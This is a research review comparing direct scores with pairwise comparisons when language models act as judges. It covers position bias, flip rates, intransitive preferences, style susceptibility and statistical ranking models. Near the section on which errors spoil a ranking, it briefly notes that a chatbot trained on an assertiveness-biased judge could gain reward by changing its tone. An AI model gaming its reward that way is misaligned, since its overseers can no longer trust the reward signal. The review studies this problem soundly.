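| Judge | Prompts | Recovery from 4 scores | Recovery from 6 comparisons | Recovery from 4 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

The six comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens as the four scores. They may have done worse here partly because comparisons can contradict one another and leave no clear winner.

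These samples are small, and the 40 prompts for GPT-5 look unusual. GPT-5's scores recovered 79.8% of the possible gain on them, against 21% in the main test, so either the prompts or their labels must differ considerably from the rest. Four comparisons also gave a better result than six, which is odd because the extra two should have added information. The tests show that an advantage on pairs does not automatically carry over to larger sets, but not which format is generally better at choosing among four answers.

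### How much depends on the judge

Landesberg also had five other judges score the four answers to each of 500 prompts. None of them made comparisons in this test.

| Judge | Tied pairs | Right order, among pairs not tied | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.8% | 76.5% | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.7% | 77.7% | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.8% | 74.8% | 0.47 | 43.6% |
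| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.2% | 66.4% | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.7% | 60.4% | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The table lets us roughly separate ties from pairs scored in the wrong order. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 gave tied scores about equally often, but Claude's recovery was more than twice as high because it was right far more often when its scores differed. GPT-5.2's advantage over Claude came from giving different scores to many more pairs, since it was no more accurate on the pairs it separated.

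GPT-5.2's direct scores of four answers recovered a larger share of the possible gain than GPT-5's comparisons of two. The prompts also differed, so this isn't a fair comparison of the formats, but it shows that asking for a number doesn't always produce many ties. The judges' ranking could also depend on the source of the reference labels, since a judge that tends to agree with that source would look better.

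How well direct scores work also depends on the material being graded. On 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models, their recovery was 86.7%, with only 19.4% of pairs tied. On 512 mathematics prompts with answers that were either right or wrong, recovery was 31.8%.

Breaking ties doesn't help much unless the judge has more information to break them with. In a trial on 500 prompts, Landesberg collected five scores for each answer and averaged them. This cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but the accuracy of the choices rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Using answer length to adjust the scores also broke ties. Averaged over the five judges, this raised recovery by 2.6 points but lowered the accuracy of pair ordering by 3.7 points.

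### When the scale is wrong

Errors in a judge's scale are the easiest of its faults to correct, if people have graded some of the same answers. A researcher can fit a curve that converts the judge's scores to the reference scale. If the curve always rises, a higher score stays higher after conversion. Landesberg applied this correction to the five judges, and the overall correlation rose by 23% on average, while recovery fell by 0.3 points. The correction made the scores look more accurate, but the judges still chose the same answers, apart from chance differences in how ties were broken.

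Many studies of grading use measures that mix errors in scale with errors in order. One such measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. LCES, a method by Shibata and Miyamura (2025), grades essays by comparing them in pairs. Uehara (2026) reports in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* that these comparisons raised kappa with human grades from 0.021 to 0.633 on a collection of learners' essays, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge.

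The gap is large, but a kappa near zero doesn't show what was wrong with the scores. A judge that gives every essay the same grade has a kappa of 0, but kappa can also be low for a judge that ranks every essay correctly and grades each one two points too high. For example, if the true grades are 1, 2 and 3 in equal numbers and the judge gives 3, 4 and 5, its kappa is 0.25.

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far language models' marks in mathematics were from an expert's. It collected 224 exam answers by high-school students, 16 for each of 14 problems. Four language models marked them, using a reference solution that showed how many points each step was worth. The models read a checked transcription of the students' handwriting and had to explain each mark. They also marked 224 answers that smaller language models had written to the same problems. The table gives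 the share of marks that matched the expert's exactly and the share that were off by two points or more.

| Judge | Students' answers: exact | Students' answers: off by 2 or more | Models' answers: exact | Models' answers: off by 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 57.8% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 67.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 51.6% | 26.9% |
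| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 37.4% | 43.4% |

A second human marked 50 of the students' answers. The two markers gave the same mark to 82% of them and never differed by two points, so the marking scheme was clear enough for people to apply consistently. Many tests use only model-written answers, which would have made the judges look considerably better here.

In the four cases that Mao and colleagues describe in detail, Gemini marked well above the expert. Out of 14 points, the expert gave 2, 1, 9 and 5, while Gemini gave 11, 7, 14 and 10. Gemini's marks were more than six points too high on average, but it ordered five of the six possible pairs correctly. The researchers picked these cases because of their large errors, so the cases illustrate a shifted scale but don't show how common it is.

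In the first of these cases, the student made an algebra mistake near the start of a trigonometry problem. Gemini identified this as a major error but deducted less than the expert did, because it gave credit for the later work, where the logic was still valid. The expert gave no points for that work.

This type of disagreement accounted for 26 of the 64 cases in which Gemini's mark was off by at least two points. In another 20, the expert penalised gaps in the logic more heavily than Gemini did. The remaining 18 involved missing steps or unusual presentation.

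The instructions may have encouraged generous marking. The judges' instructions were to focus on mathematical understanding rather than formatting, and to reward correct reasoning even if the presentation could be better. Human markers, by contrast, took points off for missing steps. Still, examples of the expected standard made little difference. When the prompt included one high-scoring and one low-scoring answer to the same problem, with their marks, Qwen and Gemini still matched the expert on fewer than 40% of the students' answers.

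Mao and colleagues measured how far each mark was from the expert's and found that the judges were poor at giving exact marks. They didn't test whether the judges ranked the students correctly or ask them to compare students, so their results don't show whether the judges would have been better, or just as poor, at choosing the stronger of two students.

### Coarse scores in a good order

Direct scores can produce a useful ranking even when there are many ties. Uehara tested this with recordings of 130 second-language English speakers in a role-play about part-time jobs. About 80 trained raters had graded each recording, and the average of their grades was the reference label. The judge, DeepSeek-chat, gave each recording a single fluency score without hearing it, using a transcript with figures on how often and how long the speaker had paused.

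The judge used only about six different scores, and 27% of pairs tied. Even so, its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.774 with the average human rating. Spearman correlation compares only ranks, so a shifted scale doesn't affect it. The average trained rater reached 0.62 against the same reference, and the median rater 0.73.

The result may differ from Landesberg's partly because the speakers varied widely in ability. Their average ratings ran from 1.74 to 8.57 on a ten-point scale. Six levels are enough to separate weak speakers from strong ones, but are much less useful for choosing among four answers of similar quality. The pause figures also helped the judge a great deal. A formula that combined five measurements from the recordings, mainly of timing, reached 0.764 without a language model.

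Combining the formula with the judge's scores raised the correlation to 0.818. Uehara attributes the gain mainly to the formula ordering speakers whom the judge had tied. The formula broke these ties with new information, unlike the repeated scores in Landesberg's trial. The study used only one judge and no comparisons, so it can't show whether comparing speakers would have worked better still.

Comparisons can avoid ties and still produce a poor ranking. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, had eight small open models compare machine-written summaries of news articles, with 16 summaries for each of 100 articles. Each model compared every pair in both orders, and the researchers ranked each article's summaries by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to its choices. The rankings' Spearman correlation with human scores, averaged over four aspects of quality, ranged from 0.16 for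 Llama 3.2 3B to 0.50 for Gemma 2 9B. Llama's ranking had a correlation of almost exactly zero on whether a summary was consistent with its article.

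## How reliable are the comparisons themselves?

A judge's comparisons can contradict one another as well as disagree with reference labels. The verdict may change when the two answers swap places in the prompt, or when the same question is asked again. The judge may also rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

Researchers have measured all three faults, at rates from almost zero to more than half of the pairs. The contradictions occur mainly in pairs of similar quality, so comparisons can still produce a good overall ranking. The faults do more harm when a judge has to choose between similar answers, or when something irrelevant biases it in the same direction every time.

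### Swapping the order

The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge picks a different answer when the order of the two answers is swapped. Position bias is the judge's net tendency to pick the answer in one position. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, calculate it as the absolute difference between one half and the share of verdicts for the answer shown first. Suppose a judge picks the first answer in both orders on 10% of pairs, and the second answer in both orders on another 10%. Its flip rate is 20%, but its position bias is zero because it picks each position equally often overall.

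Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. They set the temperature to 0, so the software always takes the most probable token, and switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it. They used pairs of chatbot answers with human verdicts from MT-Bench, and 350 harder pairs labeled for objective correctness from JudgeBench. The table shows eight of the judges.

| Judge | Released | Position bias, MT-Bench | Verdicts matching the label, JudgeBench |
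|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 0.002 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.004 | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.038 | 96% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 0.057 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.083 | 81% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 0.094 | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 0.125 | 80% |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 0.192 | 65% |

The best of these judges had almost no lean and were nearly always right on JudgeBench, but a recent release date didn't guarantee either. Among the 16 judges whose flip rates the researchers measured, the median rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, where the pairs are harder. Llama 3.3 70B flipped on 8% of MT-Bench pairs and 25% of JudgeBench pairs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

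Flip rates can be much higher on other material. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight judges compare chatbot answers that contained advertising. On average, 31% of verdicts were inconsistent when the answers switched places, and the rate was 24% for the most consistent judge. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the same position in both orders on 55.6% of pairs in one dataset. A judge that picked at random would do so on about 50%.

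The direction of position bias also depends on the task. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had GPT-5.4-mini compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality. When swapping the order of a pair changed its verdict, it had favoured the first position 97% of the time with the school texts but only 3% of the time with the essays. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest position bias of 0.041 on MT-Bench, yet *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs of news summaries on which its verdict depended on the order, and on 794 of them it chose the second summary both times. A researcher therefore can't measure a judge's position bias on one task and use that figure to correct its results on another.

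### Asking again

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare a pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. The temperature was the default of 1, so the software sampled tokens according to their probabilities. On average, 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the most common verdict on the same task.

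Most of this instability came from a minority of tasks. The median rates were 4% and 6%, but each judge's rate exceeded 20% on eight tasks. On one reasoning task, 56% of GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts differed from its most common one, which can happen because a tie counts as a third outcome. The order of the two answers varied at random between repeats, so some of these changes are probably due to that order rather than chance.

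At temperature 0, the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. They didn't reach zero, probably because of small numerical differences in how OpenAI's servers process requests. Yagubyan also tried a second prompt with the same meaning on ten of the tasks, and the majority verdict changed in five of 20 cases.

Other judges are more consistent when a comparison is repeated. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which compares a model called JEV with language models on political science tasks, sent 493 comparisons to JEV twice and got the same winner 98.6% of the time. But a consistent judge can still be wrong. One that always chose the first answer would agree with itself perfectly. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias, even though its self-agreement on repeated questions was 0.992 out of a maximum of 1.

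### Winners between nearly equal scores

Yagubyan also had the two judges score each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The mean scores of the two answers to a task differed by only 0.19 points on average for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yet the same judges usually picked a winner in the comparisons. Yagubyan concludes that forcing a choice can turn a weak or nonexistent preference into a verdict that looks decisive.

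That conclusion may be right for some tasks, but the experiment can't establish it. Nearly all the answers were good, with averages of 9.3 and 9.4, so the scale left little room to show that one was better. In Landesberg's test, which had reference labels, GPT-5 often picked the right winner between answers it had scored equally. Yagubyan's tasks had no reference labels, so we can't tell whether the judges' preferences reflected real differences. The paper's statistical test also measures whether one model's answers scored higher across all 29 tasks, so it could show no difference even if every task had a clear winner, as long as the wins were evenly divided.

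The scores were not stable either. About 45% of their variance came from the judge giving the same answer different scores, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If this noise were normally distributed, the difference between two single scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.85. Single scores would then put two answers in the wrong order 34% of the time if the true gap between them was 0.36, and 41% of the time if it was 0.19. By this rough calculation, scoring each answer once would order these pairs less consistently than comparing them once.

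On 21 of 29 tasks in the same study, GPT-4o-mini chose the answer labelled A in most of its verdicts. Yagubyan reports this as a preference for the first position, but acknowledges that GPT-4o-mini may have favoured its own writing, because it had written every answer A.

### Preferences that run in a circle

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions among comparisons and between comparisons and scores. The questions came from MT-Bench and another set of difficult chatbot prompts. Each judge compared every pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. Direct scores ranged from 1 to 5.

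| Judge | Pairs where score and comparison conflict | Sets of four answers with a contradiction | Sets of five answers with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 32.4% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 7.2% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 11.7% | 24.3% |

The conflicts in the second column include pairs in which the lower-scored answer won the comparison, pairs with equal scores but a declared winner, and pairs with different scores but a declared tie. Equal scores are common on a five-point scale, so these percentages are only an upper limit on how often the lower-scored answer won.

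The last two columns need similar care. A set of four answers contains four possible triples and a set of five contains ten, so larger sets have more chances to contain a contradiction. Most of the contradictions involved ties, such as A equal to B and B equal to C, but A better than C. A sensible judge can produce this pattern if it can't detect small differences. Suppose essays A, B and C have true qualities of 3, 2 and 1, and the judge can't detect differences smaller than 1.5. It will call A equal to B and B equal to C, and correctly rank A above C.

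Full circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are rarer. If a judge picked every winner by coin toss, a quarter of all triples would form a circle, because two of the eight possible sets of outcomes are circles. Brocai and Becker tested six small models from OpenAI, Mistral and Google on the school texts and the essays, and the rate of full circles was 0.0% in all 12 cases.

Qian and colleagues report a far higher average of 44% for eight small models that compared how engaging chatbot replies were. Ordinary circles can't account for all of that, because with six replies and one winner per pair, at most eight of the 20 triples (40%) can form a circle. The count probably also includes pairs whose winner depended on the order in which the replies were shown.

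### Swayed by style

Some errors push every verdict the same way. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether style could change which answer a judge chose. The researchers recorded the judge's choices between pairs of answers from MT-Bench. They then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite each losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, and instructed it to leave the facts and any mistakes unchanged. The judges were two Llama and two Qwen models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

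After the rewrite, the judges switched their preference to the previously losing answer in about 35% of comparisons. When they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, their preference switched in only about 9%. The gap was similar for all four judges and all three styles. The order of the answers can't explain the gap, because the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and combined the results.

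Scores may look stable only because they are insensitive to differences between answers, so a second experiment used answers whose quality a program could check. Each prompt came with three formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and the judges were to consider only whether an answer followed them. When an answer and its restyled version both followed every instruction, the correct verdict was a tie. The judges gave the two versions equal scores 85% to 93% of the time. When they compared the versions directly, they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, even though the prompt allowed it.

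The researchers then gave the judges one answer that followed all the instructions and another that broke some of them. Scores and comparisons both usually identified the better answer, especially when the other broke several instructions. When the worse answer sounded more assertive, the scores remained about as accurate, but the comparisons became much less accurate, particularly if that answer broke only one or two instructions.

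This is the clearest case in which direct scores work better, and it involves a narrow, explicit standard that a judge can apply to one answer at a time. For the open-ended answers from MT-Bench, the researchers measured only whether verdicts changed, so the 35% shows how susceptible the verdicts were, not how often they were wrong. A judge comparing two answers can pick a winner because of a difference in style that it should have ignored, while a judge scoring them can fail to separate them, as the many ties in Landesberg's test showed.

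Newer judges may at least be less susceptible to length. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges. However, they used only one prompt and existing answers. Tripathi and colleagues' elaborate rewrites also used denser, more academic language.

### Which errors spoil a ranking?

Brocai and Becker argue that researchers worry too much about inconsistency in general. Their argument starts from the Bradley–Terry model. If one item's hidden score exceeds another's by Δ, it wins with probability

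*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−Δ</sup>).

The odds of winning are *p*/(1 − *p*) = *e*<sup>Δ</sup>, so reversing a verdict changes its log-probability by Δ. When Δ is 0.1, the better item wins 52% of the time, and a reversal hardly matters to the fit. When Δ is 3, it should win 95% of the time, and a reversal is strong evidence that something is wrong. Reversals on close pairs are expected and tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but errors on pairs that are far apart can move an item to the wrong part of the ranking.

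In one simulation, all the judges agreed with human verdicts on 60% of pairs, but they erred on different pairs. The judges whose errors fell mainly on distant pairs produced much worse rankings.

The experiment with real models used 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability, and 200 student essays with human grades. The table gives the results for the school texts. Consistency is the share of pairs for which the judge picked the same winner in both orders, and the last column is the Spearman correlation between the judge's ranking and the teachers'.

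| Judge | Consistency, all pairs | Closest quarter | Farthest quarter | Correlation with teachers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 84% | 73% | 97% | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |

Gemma 3 4B gave contradictory answers on 78% of pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on only 22%, yet their rankings were about equally good. Across six judges and two sets of texts, consistency on distant pairs correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.90. The correlation for close pairs was 0.25, which could easily be chance, but 12 data points are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

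The argument holds for ranking a varied collection, such as 200 essays from weak to excellent. It gives little support for using comparisons in best-of-n selection, where all the answers may be close in quality and the choice depends on the pairs that matter least to a long ranking. It also assumes that errors on close pairs cancel out. If a judge always prefers the more assertive of two similar answers, the fitted reward function will reward assertiveness, and a chatbot trained on it can get a higher reward by changing its tone. Tripathi and colleagues showed a simple version of this problem by making the answers of three low-ranked chatbots more assertive. The chatbots rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons, but less in one based on scores.

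### More than one ordering

The Bradley–Terry model treats a contradiction as noise around a single set of hidden scores. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested that assumption with seven open models. The models compared pairs of jokes by how funny they were, people by which one a runaway car should sacrifice, cities by population, and isotopes by half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the researchers repeated every comparison with four prompts and with the two items in both orders.

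If choices come from one set of scores plus independent noise, win rates must follow a rule. For example, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A must beat C at least 80% of the time. The models' choices broke this rule by more than chance would allow in nearly every case, even when the researchers analysed each prompt and order separately. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

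Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's answers come from several orderings, each consistent in itself. The software's random sampling would bring out one ordering on one occasion and another the next time. Their formula for the probability that *i* beats *j* is

*p*<sub>*ij*</sub> = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> π<sub>*k*</sub> [α<sub>*k*</sub>/2 + (1 − α<sub>*k*</sub>) σ(θ<sub>*ik*</sub> − θ<sub>*jk*</sub>)],

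where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>), π<sub>*k*</sub> is the weight of ordering *k*, θ<sub>*ik*</sub> is item *i*'s score in that ordering, and α<sub>*k*</sub> is the chance of a purely random choice. This mixture predicted comparisons that the researchers had held back better than a single Bradley–Terry scale did.

The effective number of orderings is 1 when a single ordering has all the weight and 2 when two share it equally. For the sacrifice question, it was 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, 2.6 for human respondents and 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B. Gemma 4 also had only one ordering for cities and isotopes, but an effective number of 3.1 for jokes.

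A model whose comparisons fit several orderings may not have several sets of values. OLMo 3 7B had an effective number of 4.9 orderings for city populations, where only one order is correct, so different mistaken associations could produce the same pattern. The highest counts are also uncertain because the fitting method became less accurate on artificial data with five orderings. A judge that weighs several qualities at once can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A without having separate orderings, an explanation that Chawla and colleagues mention but set aside.

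Whatever the cause, a single reward scale can't represent such preferences fully. Suppose a judge is equally likely to rank three items ABC, BCA or CAB, from best to worst. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these results gives all three items the same number, so an agent would have no reason to prefer any of them, even though the judge prefers one item two to one in every pair. Repeating the comparisons would only confirm the two-to-one split. When the orderings have more in common, the fitted numbers are a compromise that may match none of them. A single scale loses little when one ordering dominates, as with Gemma 4 on three of the four tasks.

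### What the remedies cost

The standard remedy for position bias is to ask the judge about each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts differ. This doubles the number of calls to the judge, which already grows quickly with the number of answers because *n* answers form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs.

| Method | Calls for 4 answers | Calls for 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| One direct score per answer | 4 | 16 |
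| Each pair once | 6 | 120 |
| Each pair in both orders | 12 | 240 |
| Each pair 11 times, in random order | 66 | 1,320 |
| Each pair in both orders, by eight judges | 96 | 1,920 |

Swapping the order of the answers removes the net advantage of a position but leaves many ties if the judge strongly favors one position. Wang, Song and colleagues get more information from the same two calls by adding each verdict's probabilities across both orders. Suppose the judge gives answer X a probability of 0.60, answer Y 0.30 and a tie 0.10 in one order, and 0.35, 0.50 and 0.15 in the other. The usual method records a tie because each answer wins once. Adding the probabilities gives 0.95 for X, 0.80 for Y and 0.25 for a tie, so X wins.

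With this method, the share of four-answer sets with a contradiction fell from 7.2% to 1.9% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 11.7% to 2.8% for GPT-4o. Agreement with human-checked verdicts improved much less, from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama and from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o. Breaking ties removes many contradictions by itself, whether or not the ties are broken correctly. The method also requires token probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

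Letting the judge declare a tie requires no extra calls, but it helps only if the judge uses the option. The judges in Tripathi and colleagues' study rarely declared ties when they should have.

Repeating a comparison reduces random error. In Yagubyan's experiment, a single verdict matched the judge's majority over 50 verdicts about 87% of the time. Using three verdicts raised this to 90%, and using 11 raised it to 95%. On the less stable tasks, reaching 90% took 15 verdicts, and even 50 did not reach 95%. A verdict can match the judge's majority and still be wrong.

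Comparing each item with many others can also limit the effect of inconsistent verdicts, even if no pair is repeated. In *JEV versus LLMs*, about 9% of verdicts flipped when the order of the two items was swapped, but the scales fitted separately to each order correlated at 0.982.

Several judges can correct errors that one judge makes every time, provided the others don't share them. Qian and colleagues pooled the comparisons of their eight small models and fitted a parameter *s*<sub>*k*</sub> for each judge *k*. This parameter divides the difference between two items' scores before the Bradley–Terry formula turns it into a probability. For a difference of 1, a judge with *s*<sub>*k*</sub> = 0.5 should prefer the better item 88% of the time, and one with *s*<sub>*k*</sub> = 2 only 62% of the time. Judges whose comparisons fit together well get a small *s*<sub>*k*</sub> and more influence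 on the ranking. The method needs no human labels.

For news summaries, the pooled ranking correlated at 0.505 with human scores, compared with 0.494 when all judges had equal influence and 0.452 for a plain average of their probabilities. Gemma 2 9B alone had done about as well, so the jury took eight times as many calls for almost no improvement over the best single judge. The jury's advantage is that it can be used without knowing beforehand which judge is best.

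Giving more influence to consistent judges is also risky. A judge that always preferred the longer summary would be perfectly consistent, and if most of the jury did the same, the pooled ranking would also favor longer summaries. Qian and colleagues note that without human labels, no method can distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a minority that is right.

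## Why does a comparison demand less of a model than a score?

Comparisons have their own faults, but a judge can often tell which of two answers is better even after giving them the same score. Two possible reasons apply to any judge, human or machine. A score needs a scale, which many tasks don't supply, and a comparison can cancel errors that affect both answers. Writing a judgement as digits may cause further errors.

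### A number needs a scale

Length has a zero and a unit, so two people with rulers get the same number. But a judge asked to rate an image from 0 to 1 is often told only what a 1 looks like. If the goal is to open a drawer and the image shows it halfway out, a judge that goes by distance might give it 0.5, while one that treats gripping the handle as the hard part might give it 0.8. The task doesn't determine which score is right, but both judges would rank the half-open drawer as closer to the goal than a closed one.

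Let *q* be an item's quality on one scale. Any function that always rises with *q*, such as *q*³ or *q*/2 + 0.5, gives another scale that puts items in the same order. To compare A and B, a judge only needs the sign of *q*<sub>A</sub> − *q*<sub>B</sub>, which is the same on all these scales. To score them, it has to choose one scale and keep to it. A teacher marking essays can do this by looking back at earlier ones, but a language model that receives each item in a separate call has no record of how it used the scale before, unless the prompt includes one.

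Comparing two answers still requires a criterion, since one may be safer and the other more complete. A class label requires a criterion and one boundary, which is more than a comparison needs but less than the full scale that a score needs.

Some tasks do define a unit, as the marking scheme did in Mao and colleagues' mathematics test. The language models still gave most of the students' answers a different mark from the expert's, so a well-defined scale doesn't guarantee that a judge can apply it.

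### An error that cancels

The second explanation is easiest to see in a simple model. Its numbers are invented and don't describe any particular judge. Let the score for an item be

*s* = *q* + *o* + *e*,

where *q* is the item's true quality, *o* is an offset that the judge sets afresh at each call, and *e* is noise that affects each item separately. The offset represents how generous the judge happens to be in that call. Both errors follow normal distributions with mean 0. The offset has a standard deviation of 2 and the noise one of 0.5, and item A is truly better than item B by 1.

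If the judge scores the items in separate calls, the difference between the scores is

*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub> = 1 + (*o*<sub>1</sub> − *o*<sub>2</sub>) + (*e*<sub>A</sub> − *e*<sub>B</sub>).

The variances of independent errors add, so this difference has a variance of 4 + 4 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 8.5 and a standard deviation of about 2.92. The scores are in the right order when the difference is positive, which happens with probability Φ(1/2.92), or about 63%, where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

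If the judge compares both items in one call, they share the same offset, which cancels in the difference. The remaining variance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.71. The judge now picks the better item with probability Φ(1/0.71), or about 92%.

The advantage depends on how much the offset varies from call to call.

| Standard deviation of the offset | Two separate scores in the right order | One comparison right |
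|---|---|---|
| 0 (same offset in every call) | 92% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 92% |
| 1 | 74% | 92% |
| 2 | 63% | 92% |
| 4 | 57% | 92% |

In the first row the advantage vanishes, because a constant offset doesn't change the order of the scores.

The model also suggests why rough labels can work. Suppose the judge calls an item good when its score exceeds a fixed boundary. The judge labels an item correctly 69% of the time when its true quality is 1 above the boundary, and 93% of the time when it is 3 above. This fits the success of Zheng and colleagues' "helpful" labels, which only had to pick out extremely helpful messages.

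Comparing two items doesn't remove an error that affects only one of them, such as undeserved credit for an assertive tone. Comparisons can also add an error, such as a preference for whichever item comes first. If that preference is equal to one point of quality and the items are in random order, the 92% in the model falls to 75%.

According to the model, the gain comes from judging both items in one call, whatever form the reply takes. A judge that scored both items in the same reply would apply the same offset to both, so the difference between its scores would be as reliable as a comparison. Averaging separate scores would also help, but it would take 17 scores for each item to match one comparison.

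Landesberg's results allow a rough check of that last prediction. In the model, averaging five scores per item raises the share of correctly ordered pairs from 63% to 78%. When Landesberg averaged five scores per answer, the accuracy of the choices rose by only three percentage points. The two measures aren't the same, but such a small gain suggests that most of the errors recurred at every call, and the model's changing offset doesn't describe those errors. Comparisons may have had another advantage in Landesberg's experiment. For instance, if two answers give different results for the same sum, a judge that sees both can detect that at least one is wrong.

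### How people judge magnitudes

Psychologists worked on these questions long before language models existed. In 1927, Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the observation that people give different verdicts on the same pair on different occasions. He concluded that the impression an item makes must fluctuate. His law relates the distance between two items, *S*<sub>1</sub> − *S*<sub>2</sub>, to how often people prefer the first:

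*S*<sub>1</sub> − *S*<sub>2</sub> = *x*<sub>12</sub> √(σ<sub>1</sub>² + σ<sub>2</sub>² − 2*r*σ<sub>1</sub>σ<sub>2</sub>)

The σ's are the standard deviations of the two impressions, and *r* is the correlation between their fluctuations within one judgement. The share of verdicts for the first item is Φ(*x*<sub>12</sub>), so *x*<sub>12</sub> is 0 when people are evenly split and 1.41 when 92% prefer the first item.

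This formula gives both results of the model above, where each score has an error variance of 4.25. In separate calls the errors are unrelated, so *r* is 0 and the square root is 2.92. In a joint comparison the errors share the offset, so *r* is 4/4.25, or about 0.94, and the square root is 0.71.

Thurstone described a human version of the shared offset. Someone in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both of two handwriting samples, which makes *r* positive. Contrast lowers *r*, because an unusually fine sample can make the one beside it look worse. If contrast lowered *r* to −0.5 in the model, a comparison would be right only 61% of the time, slightly less often than two separate scores.

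For complex items such as handwriting or children's drawings, Thurstone thought it safe to assume that *r* is zero. If he was right, comparing such items cancels none of the error in judging them. He made the assumption partly to simplify the calculations, and whether it holds for essays or chatbot answers is an open question.

He also stated that the scale has no natural zero or unit. The researcher picks one item as the zero and uses the spread of its impressions as the unit. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone later called this unit "frankly subjective".

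### The limits of absolute judgement

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviews experiments in which people named or numbered one stimulus at a time. In one, listeners assigned a number to each tone they heard and then learned the correct answer. They never confused the tones when there were only two or three different ones, and rarely did with four, but they often made mistakes with five or more.

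Miller measured performance in bits, where one bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely options. The listeners' answers conveyed at most about 2.5 bits, enough to tell six tones apart without error. The limit was about 2.3 bits for loudness and 1.9 for the saltiness of water. The average over all the qualities he considered was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 categories.

In another experiment, a finer response scale didn't help people judge the position of a pointer between two marks. Some could answer with any number from 0 to 100, while others could use only the positions that occurred. Both groups conveyed about 3.25 bits, enough to distinguish roughly ten positions. GPT-5 used only about 20 of 101 possible scores, which looks similar but may have a different cause.

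Miller's limit applies to stimuli that vary in only one respect, and even then some people with absolute pitch can identify 50 or 60 tones. People can recognise hundreds of faces, which differ in many ways. In the laboratory, adding a second dimension raised the limit, though by less than simple addition would predict. Chatbot answers also differ in many ways, so the limit of six or seven categories doesn't apply to judges that grade them.

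*Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) asks why people do so badly at this task when they can easily tell the same stimuli apart in pairs. In one experiment it reviews, people distinguished two neighbouring stimuli almost perfectly when these were the only two in the set, but considerably less accurately when they belonged to a larger set. Spacing the stimuli further apart also made little difference to accuracy once people could tell neighbours apart, so the difficulty doesn't seem to lie in perception.

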